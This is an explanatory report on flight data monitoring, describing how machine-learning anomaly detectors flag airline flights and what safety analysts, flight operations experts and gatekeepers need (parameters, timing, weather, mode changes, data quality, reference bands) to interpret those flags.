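# Explaining flagged flights to safety analysts and flight operations experts

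## What happens between a machine-learning flag and a safety decision?

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine analysis of data recorded on ordinary flights to find safety problems before they lead to an accident. In the United States it is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). British rules require an FDM programme for every aeroplane they cover, while American operators take part voluntarily. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 filing by the Federal Aviation Administration, lists 57 operators with a programme and four awaiting approval.

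For most of its history, FDM has meant checking each flight against limits that experts set in advance. Machine-learning software instead learns what flights usually look like and flags those that fit the pattern badly. Someone then has to dismiss the flag, watch for repeats or pass it on for investigation, a choice known as triage. How much help that person needs depends on what happens before and after the flag, as an imaginary flight shows.

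Suppose an airliner is approaching a busy airport and stays high longer than usual. It descends steeply, passes 1,000 feet a little fast, slows down and lands without trouble. The crew files no report.

### From the recorder to the exceedance check

Throughout the flight, sensors supply parameters, which are single recorded quantities such as airspeed, pitch angle or autopilot mode. An acquisition unit sends them to the crash-protected flight data recorder, which accident investigators use. On many aircraft, it also sends them to a quick access recorder, whose memory card staff can easily remove. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a circular that is still active, some quick access recorders hold more than 2,000 parameters, and most systems sample most parameters once per second.

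Ground staff collect the card, or the aircraft sends the data over a wireless link at the gate. In *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) calls the person who runs the system from day to day the "replay operative" and says that operators typically compile their data at least monthly. The analyst may therefore first see the flight weeks after it landed.

Software converts the raw binary data into feet, knots and degrees, and divides the flight into phases such as climb, approach and landing. Mistakes at this stage can produce false flags. *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), from the industry group European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum, gives examples. Software that relies on groundspeed alone will misjudge where the landing ends when an aircraft leaves the runway on a high-speed taxiway, because the aircraft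 is moving faster than aircraft usually taxi. Some software mistakes maintenance work for a flight. Sensors also freeze, drift or produce spikes, so an analyst has to rule out bad data before asking what the pilots did.

The software then searches for exceedances, which are events it records when a parameter crosses a preset limit. The limits come from the flight manual, the airline's standard procedures and general good airmanship. In one FAA example, the first limit is a bank angle of 45 degrees and the second is 60 degrees, above which the airline may decide to contact the crew. Many rules combine several conditions, and some require a condition to last for a set time so that momentary spikes do not count.

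Airlines commonly grade exceedances by severity. The scheme below is an example from EOFDM. Three of its four cases use the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which alerts pilots when the aircraft is getting dangerously close to the ground.

| Level | What the threshold marks | Example | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A departure from procedure or accepted practice | Descent rate briefly above the recommended value on approach | Monitor the trend |
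| 1 | A main safeguard approached or exceeded | TAWS "sink rate" alert | Plan to reduce the trend |
| 2 | Safety margins gone, or only the last barrier left | TAWS "pull up" alert | Root-cause analysis of each event |
| 3 | The undesired outcome itself | "Pull up" alert and a near collision with terrain | Full investigation |

The level comes from a formula applied to recorded data, but risk also depends on circumstances the formula leaves out, so a high level does not imply a high risk. For example, a fast landing may carry no immediate danger if the runway is much longer than the aircraft needs. A good outcome can also make a flight look safer than it was. CAA's *CAP 739* (2013) describes a hurried approach and long landing that avoided an overrun only because the runway offered good braking.

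Still, an exceedance is largely self-explanatory. It comes with a named limit, a value and a time, such as a bank angle of 47 degrees against a limit of 45, shortly after take-off. The analyst knows where to look and roughly why it matters, because an expert chose that limit for a reason. But a label such as "unstable approach" can cover several different deviations, and EOFDM advises operators to write their own rule if the supplier will not describe the logic in detail. An aircraft can also cross a limit for an innocent reason. In an FAA example, an aircraft is far from the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, because it is sidestepping to a parallel runway.

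The imaginary flight passed 1,000 feet just inside the speed limit. If exceedance checks were all the airline had, nobody would open its record.

### What an anomaly score adds, and what it leaves out

*Data-Driven Safety*, by NASA researchers Oza and Stephens (2021), argues for machine learning on the grounds that exceedances find known problems well but were not designed to find unknown ones. An anomaly detector scores every flight by how far it departs from the learned pattern. Most research on explaining flagged flights concerns three kinds of detector.

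Clustering methods treat each flight as a point in a space with many dimensions and look for crowded regions. ClusterAD, the best-known example, groups flights that lie close together and marks those in sparse regions as outliers. It determines the number of groups automatically, but Igenewari, Skaf and Jennions point out in *A Survey of Flight Anomaly Detection Methods* that the result is sensitive to its settings.

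One-class kernel methods learn a boundary around a training set of nominal, or typical, flights and score new flights against it. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two flights are. Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection (MKAD) combines one kernel for sequences of switch positions and modes with another for continuous quantities such as speed. In work that Igenewari and colleagues review, MKAD detected an autopilot-mode anomaly during an automatic landing but missed a high-speed approach. MKAD might well miss the imaginary flight too.

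An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a flight's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. After training on mostly ordinary flights, it reconstructs ordinary flights well and unusual ones poorly. A flight's anomaly score is usually its reconstruction error, the sum of (x − x̂)² over all parameters and time steps, where x is the recorded value and x̂ is the reconstructed one.

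Supervised models, by contrast, learn from past flights that carry a label, such as whether the landing was hard, and estimate the probability of that event. An analyst who sees a flag therefore knows which event to worry about. These models can also help find precursors, which are earlier states that make a later event more likely. Oza and Stephens give the example of a speed at the start of the descent above which the aircraft becomes unacceptably likely to be too fast at 1,000 feet.

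Suppose an autoencoder ranks the imaginary flight third on this month's list. Its score is the sum of 12,000 squared errors, one for each of 50 parameters at each second of a four-minute approach. The total does not show whether one parameter was wildly off for ten seconds or thirty were slightly off throughout. Experts have also not set a limit above which a score is considered dangerous. Attribution methods can divide the score among the parameters, but even a perfect division shows only where the flight was unusual.

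A flight can be unusual without being unsafe. Oza and Stephens separate statistical anomalies, which are rare in the data, from operational anomalies, which are real problems. They find the statistical anomalies, remove the known problems and have people sort the rest into new problems and false alarms. A stricter cut-off on the ranked list of anomalies reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. Expert time is scarce, so Oza and Stephens also want software to learn from experts' verdicts on a few well-chosen cases.

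The procedure assumes that problems are rare, which is often but not always true. CAA recounts that after a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, investigators found that the operator had an unusually high rate of hard landings on one of the airport's two runway directions. The operator had not seen this pattern when it analysed its landings by airport. A detector that learns from data like these may treat firm landings on that runway as normal. Analysts can reasonably use rarity to decide which flights to review first, but it is a poor measure of how much a flight matters.

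In 2021, according to Oza and Stephens, monitoring still relied mostly on exceedances. Reports from 2026 suggest that airlines have begun to adopt machine learning but are at an early stage. At an International Air Transport Association (IATA) webinar in February, summarised in IATA's *Key Takeaways* (2026), the LATAM airline group described safety models that combine aircraft sensor, crew and weather data and send pilots alerts before a flight. LATAM said this work was at an early stage and reported improved safety indicators, though the summary gives no figures. Delta uses machine learning every day, but on the text of safety reports.

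In June and July, about 240 aviation professionals met in Brussels to discuss the subject. The resulting report, Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), describes AI as already supporting operational monitoring, but says only that anomaly detection "may help" to reduce manual screening. Participants wanted new tools to run alongside established methods first, and they rejected AI as a decision-maker. None of these accounts gives the number of airlines that rank flights by anomaly score.

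### Who may decide what

A flag alone does not authorize any action. Under the FAA circular, a monitoring team of airline staff and pilots reviews events for validity and possible significance, then marks them for handling. At a small airline, one person may fill several of the roles described below.

The analyst opens the imaginary flight, checks that the sensors were working and sees the late, steep descent. The analyst could dismiss the flag now, but looking at other flights first is usually worthwhile because, in the FAA's experience, aggregate data are better than a single flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems. In this example, eleven other flights on the same arrival route made similar descents that month, so the analyst refers the case.

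A flagged flight goes to a subject-matter expert, known in the CAA guidance as the flight operations interpreter, who judges what the data mean in practice. This is usually a current pilot or a recently retired captain or instructor who knows the airline's aircraft and routes. The interpreter may recognise an arrival where controllers often keep aircraft high, or may be unable to tell whether the crew planned badly. A technical interpreter judges the data on engines and systems.

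Explaining a flag may require asking the crew. Only the gatekeeper, typically a captain chosen by the pilots' association, may link the data to names, and under the FAA circular nobody may follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. The conversation is confidential. In this case, the crew explains that a controller held them at altitude because of traffic below.

Other people then decide what to do. Under CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the safety manager assesses the issue and sends it to the manager in charge of the process concerned, who must act within a time that fits the issue's severity. The action may be retraining, a revised manual, or a change to air traffic control or airport procedures. A signed agreement between management and crew representatives sets the conditions for remedial training, which must not be punitive. It also sets out when the airline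 may lift confidentiality because of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. Here it makes sense to raise the arrival route with air traffic control, brief pilots to expect it, and then check whether the late descents become rarer.

A real case in the CAA's guidance followed the same route. A routine analysis of go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, found one where the crew raised the landing gear more than 30 seconds after selecting the flaps. The operator added go-arounds to its next simulator checks, where crews found that they could easily forget the gear if the pilot who was not flying missed the "positive climb" callout.

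Where a case is sent depends on what people believe caused it. If the explanation had made the imaginary flight look like poor handling, the case could have gone to the training department, and the arrival route would have stayed the same.

### Three questions an explanation may answer

"Explain this flag" can be a request for three different things, and much confusion comes from answering one when the analyst wanted another.

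*Why did the model flag the flight?* This question is about the software. For the imaginary flight, the answer might be that altitude and descent rate between 12 and 5 miles from the runway contributed most of the score, compared with a reference set of other approaches to the same runway.

The aircraft stayed high, descended steeply, and had slowed to a normal speed by landing. Recorded data show what happened on a flight fairly well, with some gaps. For example, the recorder may store pitch angle from one sensor system while the pilots' display uses three, as EOFDM notes, so the recorded pitch angle can differ from the one the crew saw.

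Flight data may not show why an event happened, since the CAA says it "only tells you what happened". In this case, a controller kept the aircraft high, but the recorder did not store that instruction. It generally captures little or nothing about other traffic, radio calls, visibility or fatigue.

The answer to one of these questions can be correct while the answer to another is wrong. If an altitude sensor freezes, "altitude caused the high score" is true of the model, even though nothing odd happened on the flight. The mistake is harder to notice when an analyst treats a reason for the score as the cause of the event. An analyst who reads that descent rate contributed most to the score may conclude that the steep descent was the problem, when the crew descended steeply because they had been left too high.

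## What do analysts and flight operations experts need to know before acting on a flag?

Researchers have published few records of what experts do with a flagged flight once they open it. One of the most detailed is *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data* (Das, Li and colleagues, 2012), which compared two detectors, ClusterAD and MKAD, with the airline's own exceedance system on the same 25,519 landings at a European airport. The exceedance system graded events from Level 1 for minor deviations to Level 3 for the most severe. All the aircraft were of one narrow-body type, and the study covered only the last 6 nautical miles before touchdown.

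When the detectors ClusterAD and MKAD were set to flag roughly the most unusual 1% of flights, ClusterAD flagged 277 and MKAD flagged 203, but only 33 flights were on both lists. Level 3 exceedances had occurred on 39 of the flights ClusterAD flagged and 12 of those MKAD flagged. An analyst reviewing a flagged flight therefore could not count on another method to confirm that it mattered.

Das and colleagues discussed selected flights with domain experts, who had charts of speed and flap setting, timelines of autopilot modes, and plots comparing the most distinctive parameters with their range on other flights. For some flights, the experts also had the wind and a map of the aircraft's track, which the detectors had not received. Das and colleagues thank two people for their expertise but give a single reading of each flight, so readers cannot tell whether the two disagreed. The paper does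 record some explanations that the experts considered and then rejected.

### Putting events in order

Both detectors flagged the same landing at every setting that Das and colleagues tried. The exceedance system had recorded only five Level 1 events on it: high speed at 50 feet, a fast approach at 500 feet, a low path at 1,200 feet, a high pitch angle at touchdown and a long flare (the raising of the nose just before landing). Level 1 events were too common to attract attention. At least 18,888 of the 25,519 flights had one, and the airline's system treated this flight as normal.

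In the reviewers' reconstruction, the aircraft met the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, from below. It was slower than most other flights at that point, and its nose was high. The pilot added power to pick up speed and then lowered the nose, which made the aircraft accelerate further. Engine power stayed high until 3 miles from touchdown, which left the speed high and unstable, and then fell sharply. At 500 feet the pilot raised the nose slightly early to slow down.

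"High airspeed" would be a correct but incomplete explanation of this flag, because the trouble seems to have begun while the aircraft was slow. The reviewers checked the weather and ruled out wind as the cause of the speed because there was almost none. They thought the crew might have lost track of the aircraft's energy (its combination of height and speed) and should ideally have broken off the landing. They said the same profile could lead to an overrun on a shorter runway.

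The data could not show what the crew believed at the time. The paper also doesn't explain why the target airspeed was 140 knots when most flights had targets of 126 to 130. Das and colleagues mention elsewhere that a landing at maximum weight calls for a higher speed, so the unusual target isn't necessarily wrong. An analyst would want to check the landing weight before treating the target speed as part of the problem.

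The order of events also matters because a parameter may look unusual when the crew was correcting a problem. *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Jasra et al., 2025) describes a flight into Detroit that the study's software flagged partly for its use of the air brakes, which are panels that slow the aircraft. The crew had used them heavily between 120 and 80 seconds before touchdown. The experts saw that the aircraft had been high and fast, and that its altitude returned to the usual profile once the air brakes were out. The air brakes did contribute to the anomaly, but the crew was using them to correct the aircraft's height and speed.

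In *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data* (Li, 2013), four airline pilots with FOQA experience judged 16 flagged approaches. In one, the aircraft was descending at almost 4,000 feet per minute at a height of 3,000 feet, and the engines were at idle until 1.3 miles from touchdown. All four pilots considered it abnormal and hazardous. The bank angle was also unusual, and one pilot suggested that the crew might have been turning on purpose to lengthen the path and lose height.

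Experts need altitude as well as timing, because they judge an approach by the height at which it becomes stable. Jasra and colleagues describe another flight that had its landing gear down only 60 seconds before touchdown and its flaps fully set less than 40 seconds before. It had passed 500 feet, the height by which visual approaches had to be stable, about 50 seconds before landing, so the crew was still configuring the aircraft too low. The experts could judge this only by lining up the gear, flaps and altitude on one timeline.

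### What the crew had selected

Mode changes are harder to read than speed or height. On two of the landings that Das and colleagues reviewed, the crew recycled the flight directors (switched them off and on again), and both detectors flagged both landings. A flight director shows the pilot what pitch and bank to fly, and recycling returns it to its default modes.

On one flagged flight, the crew was flying by hand towards the right-hand runway of a parallel pair. The map showed the aircraft moving across to the left-hand runway, and the mode record confirmed that the crew had first set up for the right. The reviewers could therefore explain the recycling as the crew's way of getting the default heading and vertical-speed modes after being given a new runway.

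That explained only part of the flag. At about 1,500 feet, the pilot changed from vertical-speed mode to "open climb", which would have increased engine power at once and taken the aircraft up to the altitude set for a missed approach. The pilot corrected this immediately. The reviewers considered the mode change an error and had no hypothesis for why a pilot would make it. The exceedance system had recorded a Level 2 event for high speed at 1,000 feet, but the reviewers thought this might be unrelated.

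On the other landing, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and immediately recycled both flight directors. The reviewers again first suspected a runway change, but this time they ruled it out using the map. They thought it more likely that the pilot had begun an automatic approach, disconnected the autopilot on seeing the runway, recycled the flight directors and decided to land by hand. The data could not confirm the pilot's intention.

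This landing also took place in very strong wind. The wind plots helped the reviewers understand odd movements in the target airspeed, the rudder and the accelerations, although the detectors had not used wind in their calculations. The exceedance system had recorded nothing. An explanation limited to "flight directors switched off and on" would have fit both landings, and an analyst would not have learned that one crew had changed runways or that the other was dealing with wind.

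To assess a flagged landing in fog, the reviewers needed to know the procedure for automatic landings. Visibility was 0.1 miles and the aircraft landed automatically, as 568 of the 25,519 flights did. Crews are required to start such an approach with two autopilots engaged, so that if one fails the other can complete the landing. This crew used one throughout, which happened in only two of the automatic landings. MKAD flagged the flight at every setting and ClusterAD at none, which fits MKAD's greater sensitivity to switch positions and modes.

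The reviewers were concerned that another failure could have disabled the automatic landing at a very bad moment. The airline's system had recorded Level 2 and 3 events on the flight, but these were for low speed at touchdown and a questionable flap setting, and neither would have led an analyst to examine the autopilots.

The paper does not establish why the crew used only one autopilot. The other may have been out of service, or the crew may have forgotten to engage it. The two landings involved different aircraft, so a fault in a single aircraft cannot explain both.

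MKAD also flagged an automatic landing with the flaps not fully extended. More than 90% of automatic landings used full flap, but the lower setting was legal. This configuration and the previous one were both statistically unusual, and a reviewer who did not know the procedures would have had little reason to worry about one more than the other.

### Information the detector never received

Jasra and colleagues excluded changing weather parameters from their model so that it would treat all flights alike. They reasoned that any weather that affected the crew would show up in other parameters. This worked for detection on a flight from Birmingham, Alabama, to Detroit. The software picked out drift angle, the difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going, and deviation from the localizer beam.

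The experts had to check the weather to find out why. The wind direction had swung from 20 to 65 degrees in about 30 seconds, with a peak wind speed of 17 knots. The crew needed almost a minute to correct the deviation, and set the gear and flaps later than intended. The experts thought the wind might have briefly distracted the crew, but that the aircraft remained safely under control. A reviewer who saw only the two parameters that the software named might have blamed the deviation on poor flying.

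A list of parameters can reveal little about a flagged flight. For a flight from Flint to Detroit, the software listed weight on wheels, flap setting and landing gear. The experts looked at the track and saw that the aircraft had approached from a different direction than most flights on that route, which is routine when weather or traffic requires it, so they called the flag a false positive.

Visibility can also change whether an approach counts as unstabilised. In one approach in Li's study, the aircraft had a strong tailwind, joined the localizer late and kept its engines at idle until 2.5 miles from the runway. One pilot wrote that the approach would count as unstabilised if the crew was in instrument conditions, meaning cloud or poor visibility, but did not know whether that was the case. Two of the four pilots rated the flight abnormal. One of the two who did not pointed out that it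 was close to stable by 500 feet.

Air traffic control instructions are the most obvious missing information. Jasra and colleagues' experts rejected one flag because the flight had made a very short approach that met the standards. They suggested that a controller or the weather might have been responsible, but did not pursue the question. A map can show that an aircraft took a short cut or changed runways, which is sometimes enough for triage. Finding out who asked for the change requires a radio recording or speaking to a controller or the crew.

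### Faulty data and faulty aircraft

The record of the windy landing in Das and colleagues' study also showed no lateral mode (the mode that controls the aircraft's heading or track) for part of the approach. But whenever an autopilot or flight director is on, a lateral and a vertical mode must both be active. The reviewers found that the navigation mode had been active until just before the final approach, and concluded that the gap was probably a recording artefact. Software could run this check too, since it relies on a rule about which modes can occur together.

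Other flights had parameters with missing values or a constant offset. Das and colleagues could not remove these flights in advance without defining a normal range for every parameter, so the detectors flagged some of them. ClusterAD flagged more of them than MKAD because it responds more strongly to large deviations in continuous parameters. A large deviation is therefore not good evidence of a real event in the flight.

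A spike can also be real but harmless. In one of Li's flights, brake pressure rose 5 to 6 miles before touchdown, where a crew has no reason to brake. One pilot thought the landing gear's control unit was probably running a self-test.

Sometimes the problem is with the aircraft. On the Detroit flight with the heavy air-brake use, the software also listed the fan and core speeds of engine number three. The experts saw that the engine responded late to the throttle and said it needed a thorough inspection. Jasra and colleagues then found a flag for the same engine the day before, on a flight from Nashville to Minneapolis. The aircraft had made another flight in between.

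The two flags together make a better case for an inspection than either does alone, but the paper reports no maintenance finding that confirms a fault. On the earlier flight, the power lever for engine three stayed at idle for the last three minutes. Low engine speed is expected at idle, so the first question is why the crew left the lever there. A technical interpreter would need to see the lever position, the engine's response and the aircraft's recent history side by side.

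Flags like these should go to different people, and some software for air traffic data already sorts them. *GURU* (2026) describes a system that assigns each anomaly to one of four main classes (data quality, operational, safety-relevant and routing) and attaches a confidence value and a trail of evidence. It works on aircraft movements rather than flight recorder data, and its developers have not yet evaluated it under realistic operating conditions. Such sorting could still save an FDM analyst time if the analyst can see the evidence and overrule the class.

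### What the airline already knows

An explanation is less useful if it repeats an exceedance. Das and colleagues describe a visual landing that was fast throughout, with the engines at idle until 1 mile from touchdown. Both detectors flagged it, but the exceedance system had already recorded four Level 3 events, including high speed at 1,000 feet and low power, so an analyst would have opened the flight anyway.

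A detector may find only a few anomalies that conventional rules miss. Jasra and colleagues examined 674 landings at Detroit by a single aircraft, using a method that compares how isolated each flight is with how isolated its neighbours are. The method flagged 26 flights, and experts confirmed 25 as anomalous. Conventional rules for a stable approach had caught 22 of those 25, so the method added three.

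The 25 out of 26 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts began with the flights the favoured method had flagged, and reviewed only 20 of the 89 other candidates. Jasra and colleagues presumed the remaining 69 were normal. The co-author credited with validation also worked for the company QuAero, so the check was not fully independent.

Detectors also miss events that exceedance systems catch. Das and colleagues examined two flights with many Level 3 exceedances that neither detector had flagged. One had a high pitch rate at landing and risked striking its tail on the runway, but pitch rate was not among the detectors' inputs. The other had two brief speed deviations, too small to raise its overall score. An analyst needs to know which parameters the detector uses, because a parameter missing from the explanation may not have been an input.

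### The list of needs

The table gathers what the reviewers used, with a case in which each item made a difference.

| What reviewers need | Question it helps to answer | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing parameters | What made the flight unusual? | One engine's speeds differed from the others' |
| Time and phase | When did it begin, and at what height did it end? | Gear and flaps still moving late in the approach |
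| Comparison with nominal flights | How far from usual was it? | Target speed of 140 knots, against 126 to 130 on most flights |
| Configuration and mode changes | What had the crew selected, and in what order? | One autopilot in fog, where procedures require two |
| Weather and air traffic control context | What was the crew responding to? | Wind direction swung from 20 to 65 degrees in 30 seconds |
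| Data quality | Could the record be wrong? | No lateral mode while a flight director was on |
| Existing exceedances | Does the airline already know? | Four Level 3 events on a fast approach at idle power |

Li's list also includes operating standards, airport information and local procedures. The flight recorder captures none of these, but the reviewers needed them to judge the landing in fog.

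Showing experts everything takes too long. In an early trial, Li gave reviewers 51 plots for each flight, and they needed at least 30 minutes per flight on average. At that pace, reviewing the most unusual 1% of the 10,528 flights on which Li later tested the detectors would take more than 50 hours. Showing only a few parameters chosen in advance would be quicker, but Li objects that the abnormal behaviour may be in a parameter nobody thought important. The selection therefore has to change from flight to flight, and reviewers have to be able to see the other parameters.

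### Two different decisions

The analyst has to decide whether the flag is real and worth passing on, based mostly on data quality, the comparison with nominal flights and the existing exceedances. For the landing in fog, the analyst would need to establish that the second autopilot stayed off until touchdown and that procedures require two autopilots, but not yet why it stayed off.

The flight operations expert has to work out what the crew faced and what should change. The same parameters would explain the flag whether an autopilot was out of service or the crew forgot to engage it. In the first case, the airline might review how it sends aircraft into fog. In the second, training or a checklist would make more sense.

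The expert also needs to know whether the event recurs. ClusterAD flagged a landing in which the crew changed runways late, with nothing worse than four Level 1 exceedances. Das and colleagues thought it might well be harmless, but they recommended tracking such landings by airport, time of day and weather, and checking whether late runway changes are associated with unstable approaches. So an analyst could reasonably dismiss that flight but keep the record of it.

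Experts do not always agree, even when they see the same data. Li measured agreement among the four pilots with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Their agreement on whether a flight was abnormal was 0.38 for flights flagged by both of Li's detectors, 0.27 for flights flagged only by the detector that compares whole approaches, and 0.04 for flights flagged only by the one that checks individual moments. Li suggests that verdicts on this last group depended on how many of the brief anomalies each pilot noticed and how seriously the pilot took them.

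These figures come from only four pilots and 16 flights. Each pilot also saw a different version of the display for a given flight, so the displays may account for some of the disagreement. But the pilots' comments point to real differences in standards. All four considered one fast approach hazardous, and one said it required a go-around but added that "not all pilots or operators see it this way". An explanation that states the airline's own criterion, and the height at which the flight failed to meet it, would at least give experts a common basis for discussion.

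Li also asked separately whether each flight was abnormal and whether it posed a safety hazard. The two sets of answers were closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Pilots who call a flight "abnormal" seem to mean that it worries them, not just that it is rare, so an analyst who forwards a flight as "abnormal" should say whether they mean rare or worrying.

Sometimes the data are not enough to judge a flight. Four pilots split two against two over one approach in which the engines stayed at idle until 2 miles from touchdown and the speed may then have dropped below target. One pilot said that someone would have to call the crew, under the usual FOQA protections, to find out what happened in the last 3 miles before touchdown. If the explanation marked those 3 miles as unresolved, the gatekeeper would know what to ask the crew about.

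### What European guidance asks of explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. The paper separates explainability for development and for use after operations from "operational explainability", which it places under human factors. An FDM analyst does not fit neatly into either category, because the analyst works after the flight but is also the software's everyday user. The paper's examples for safety management concern a central repository, safety reports and risk classification, and none is specifically about flagged flights. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

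A 2026 paper that EASA submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization says that users need information about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the safety and operational context. It also says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, which includes training, responsibility and the ability to override the system.

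The reviews support the emphasis on limitations. An analyst who knows that a detector has no wind or pitch-rate data will look for that data elsewhere. But EASA's list covers the system, while the reviewers mostly looked up information about the flight. Even if a supplier described its detector's function, limits and assumptions well, the expert might still have to find the wind shift without help.

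The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds AI techniques and more advanced automation. A separate EASA proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. It starts with the aviation domains the Act identifies and may extend to others later. An airline that wants wind, ground track and mode changes beside every flag will probably have to ask its supplier for them.

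## How is a flagged flight shown against normal flights in the same phase?

The charts that Das and colleagues showed their reviewers plot one parameter of the flagged flight as a red line along the final approach. Behind the line, a dark blue band covers the middle 50% of all the flights at each point, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and a light blue band covers the middle 90%, from the 5th to the 95th.

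An analyst can read such a chart in seconds, but what it shows depends on how someone chose the normal flights, set the start and end of the phase, and lined up aircraft that flew at different speeds. Any of these choices can move the red line into or out of the band.

### Which flights to compare with

The reference set is the group of flights used to calculate the bands. CAA guidance already calls for "all flights measurement", which can mean keeping snapshots of data from each flight to define normal practice. An airline that does this already has the data for a reference set and only has to choose which flights to include.

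EOFDM advises analysts to compare "like for like". Aircraft type is the obvious first filter, because pilots raise the nose at take-off differently in different models. Airport and runway come next, and they can matter more than expected. In *Identification of Safety Critical Scenarios for Airlines using Machine Learning*, Höhndorf and Holzapfel grouped Airbus A320 landings by airport, then by runway, and in one case by landing weight. For each group, they calculated how long after touchdown the pilots began braking manually.

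| Landings in the group | Mean time to manual braking | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All A320 landings | 11.6 s | 9.9 s |
| Munich, all runways | 9.0 s | 8.3 s |
| Munich, runway 26L | 8.0 s | 5.4 s |
| Munich, runway 08R | 17.4 s | 15.7 s |
| Zurich, runway 14 | 16.9 s | 9.2 s |
| Frankfurt, runway 07R | 20.0 s | 14.8 s |

On Munich's runway 26L, a crew that starts braking after 17 seconds has waited twice as long as the average crew. The same delay is typical on Zurich's runway 14, because the exits are at the far end and crews have little reason to slow down early. A reference set that mixed these runways would make flights look anomalous because of the airport's layout.

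Mixing data from different runways can also hide a pattern that occurs on only one of them. The Munich average of 9.0 seconds doesn't show that pilots on runway 08R take almost twice as long. The hard landings at Bristol went unnoticed for the same reason, and the CAA recommended in response that operators analyse landings by runway as well as by airport.

Approach type also makes a large difference. In Das and colleagues' data, 86% of the flights used the instrument landing system, which guides the aircraft with radio beams, and 12% flew visual approaches. When the detectors were set to flag about 10% of flights, ClusterAD flagged 5% of the instrument approaches but 39% of the visual ones. For MKAD the figures were 4% and 47%. Bands drawn mostly from instrument approaches can't separate a poor visual approach from a normal one, so an analyst should redraw the chart with visual approaches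 only, even though crews may also fly visual approaches less consistently.

Whether an approach speed is unusually fast depends on the aircraft's weight. EOFDM illustrates this kind of problem with two distributions of approach speed, one with a mean of 142 knots and a standard deviation of 6 knots, the other with a mean of 127 knots and a standard deviation of 9 knots. A speed of 151 knots is 1.5 standard deviations above the first mean and 2.7 above the second.

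Plotting airspeed minus the target speed removes most of the effect of weight, but it also hides an unusual target. For the flight with the 140-knot target, an analyst would have wanted to see both the difference and the target.

Adding filters makes the reference flights resemble the flagged one more closely, but the set soon becomes small. With 40 flights, the 5th percentile depends on the two lowest values, and the edge of the band jumps from point to point. Filters can also make some flights look unusual. The detector that Höhndorf and Holzapfel used picked out heavy landings on Frankfurt's runway 25L as an unusual group, and they trace this directly to the filter, which had selected landings of at least 60 tonnes.

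A more serious problem is that a filter can hide the behaviour the analyst is looking for. The imaginary flight, for instance, would look normal beside other flights that were high at 12 miles. A reasonable rule is to filter on circumstances the crew had to accept, such as runway, weight and wind, and not on how the crew flew. Some measures need no filter. Höhndorf and Holzapfel give the example of fuel remaining at touchdown, in minutes of flying time, which an analyst can compare across any aircraft and airport.

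### Lining the flights up

Next, software extracts the same phase from every flight. *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 90 seconds of Boeing 777 take-offs at one airline. One of the flagged flights had a late start to its take-off phase. The crew could have been slow, or the software could have extracted the phase from the wrong point. When the extraction is wrong, the chart tends to show every parameter with a normal shape but to one side of its band.

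Cutting flights into phases incorrectly can also distort the reference set. EOFDM describes a rule that measured how quickly helicopters changed pitch at take-off while their groundspeed was 15 knots or less. On an aircraft with no groundspeed parameter, the rule gave a pitch rate of zero for many flights. Bands built from those flights would extend down to zero, so a take-off with an unusually slow pitch change would look normal.

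The flights then need a common horizontal axis. Time before touchdown is the simplest choice, but it makes differences in wind look like differences in altitude. For example, two aircraft might fly the same 3-degree path, one with a groundspeed of 140 knots and the other slowed to 120 knots by a headwind. Eighty-one seconds before touchdown, the first is at about 1,000 feet and the second at about 860, so the second looks 140 feet low even though both are on the correct path.

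Distance from the runway avoids this, and it suits the imaginary flight, which was too high between 12 and 5 miles out. The distance has to be measured along the path the aircraft will fly, because an aircraft that flies past the airport before turning back may be 5 miles from the runway in a straight line and still have 15 miles to go.

Height is a natural axis for a stable approach, because airlines' rules refer to heights such as 1,000 and 500 feet. In *Applying artificial neural networks for multidimensional anomaly detection*, Nichanian, Koch and Li (2025) lined up 1,332 approaches this way, with one value for every 25 feet of the last 1,000 feet. They removed the few approaches that ended in a go-around, which would have passed some heights twice. A height axis cannot show that an aircraft is too high, because it compares flights when they are at the same height. On such a chart, the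 imaginary flight would stand out only for its descent rate.

The anchor is slightly uncertain. If the recorder stores the landing gear's contact with the ground once per second, an aircraft touching down at 140 knots covers 72 metres between samples. That hardly matters 5 miles from touchdown, but it could in a chart of the last few seconds.

### Drawing the bands

Suppose the reference set for the imaginary flight holds 400 approaches. At 8 miles from the runway, the software sorts their altitudes from lowest to highest. The 20th value is roughly the 5th percentile, the 100th is the 25th, the 300th is the 75th and the 380th is the 95th. If the 95th percentile is 2,900 feet and the flagged aircraft was at 3,600, its line is far above the light band. The software repeats this for every parameter at every point along the axis. It can also label where the flagged flight falls, such as "above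 the 95th percentile", for a language model to put into words.

A few flights with broken sensors have little effect on percentile bands, but they could badly distort bands built on the more familiar average plus or minus a few standard deviations. EOFDM shows this with 100 random values averaging about 10. Adding two false values above 1,000 moves the mean to 30.3, while the median, which is the 50th percentile, stays at 10.07.

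The method makes less sense for switches and modes, because there is no setting halfway between "autopilot on" and "autopilot off". A better chart would show the share of reference flights that had each setting at each point.

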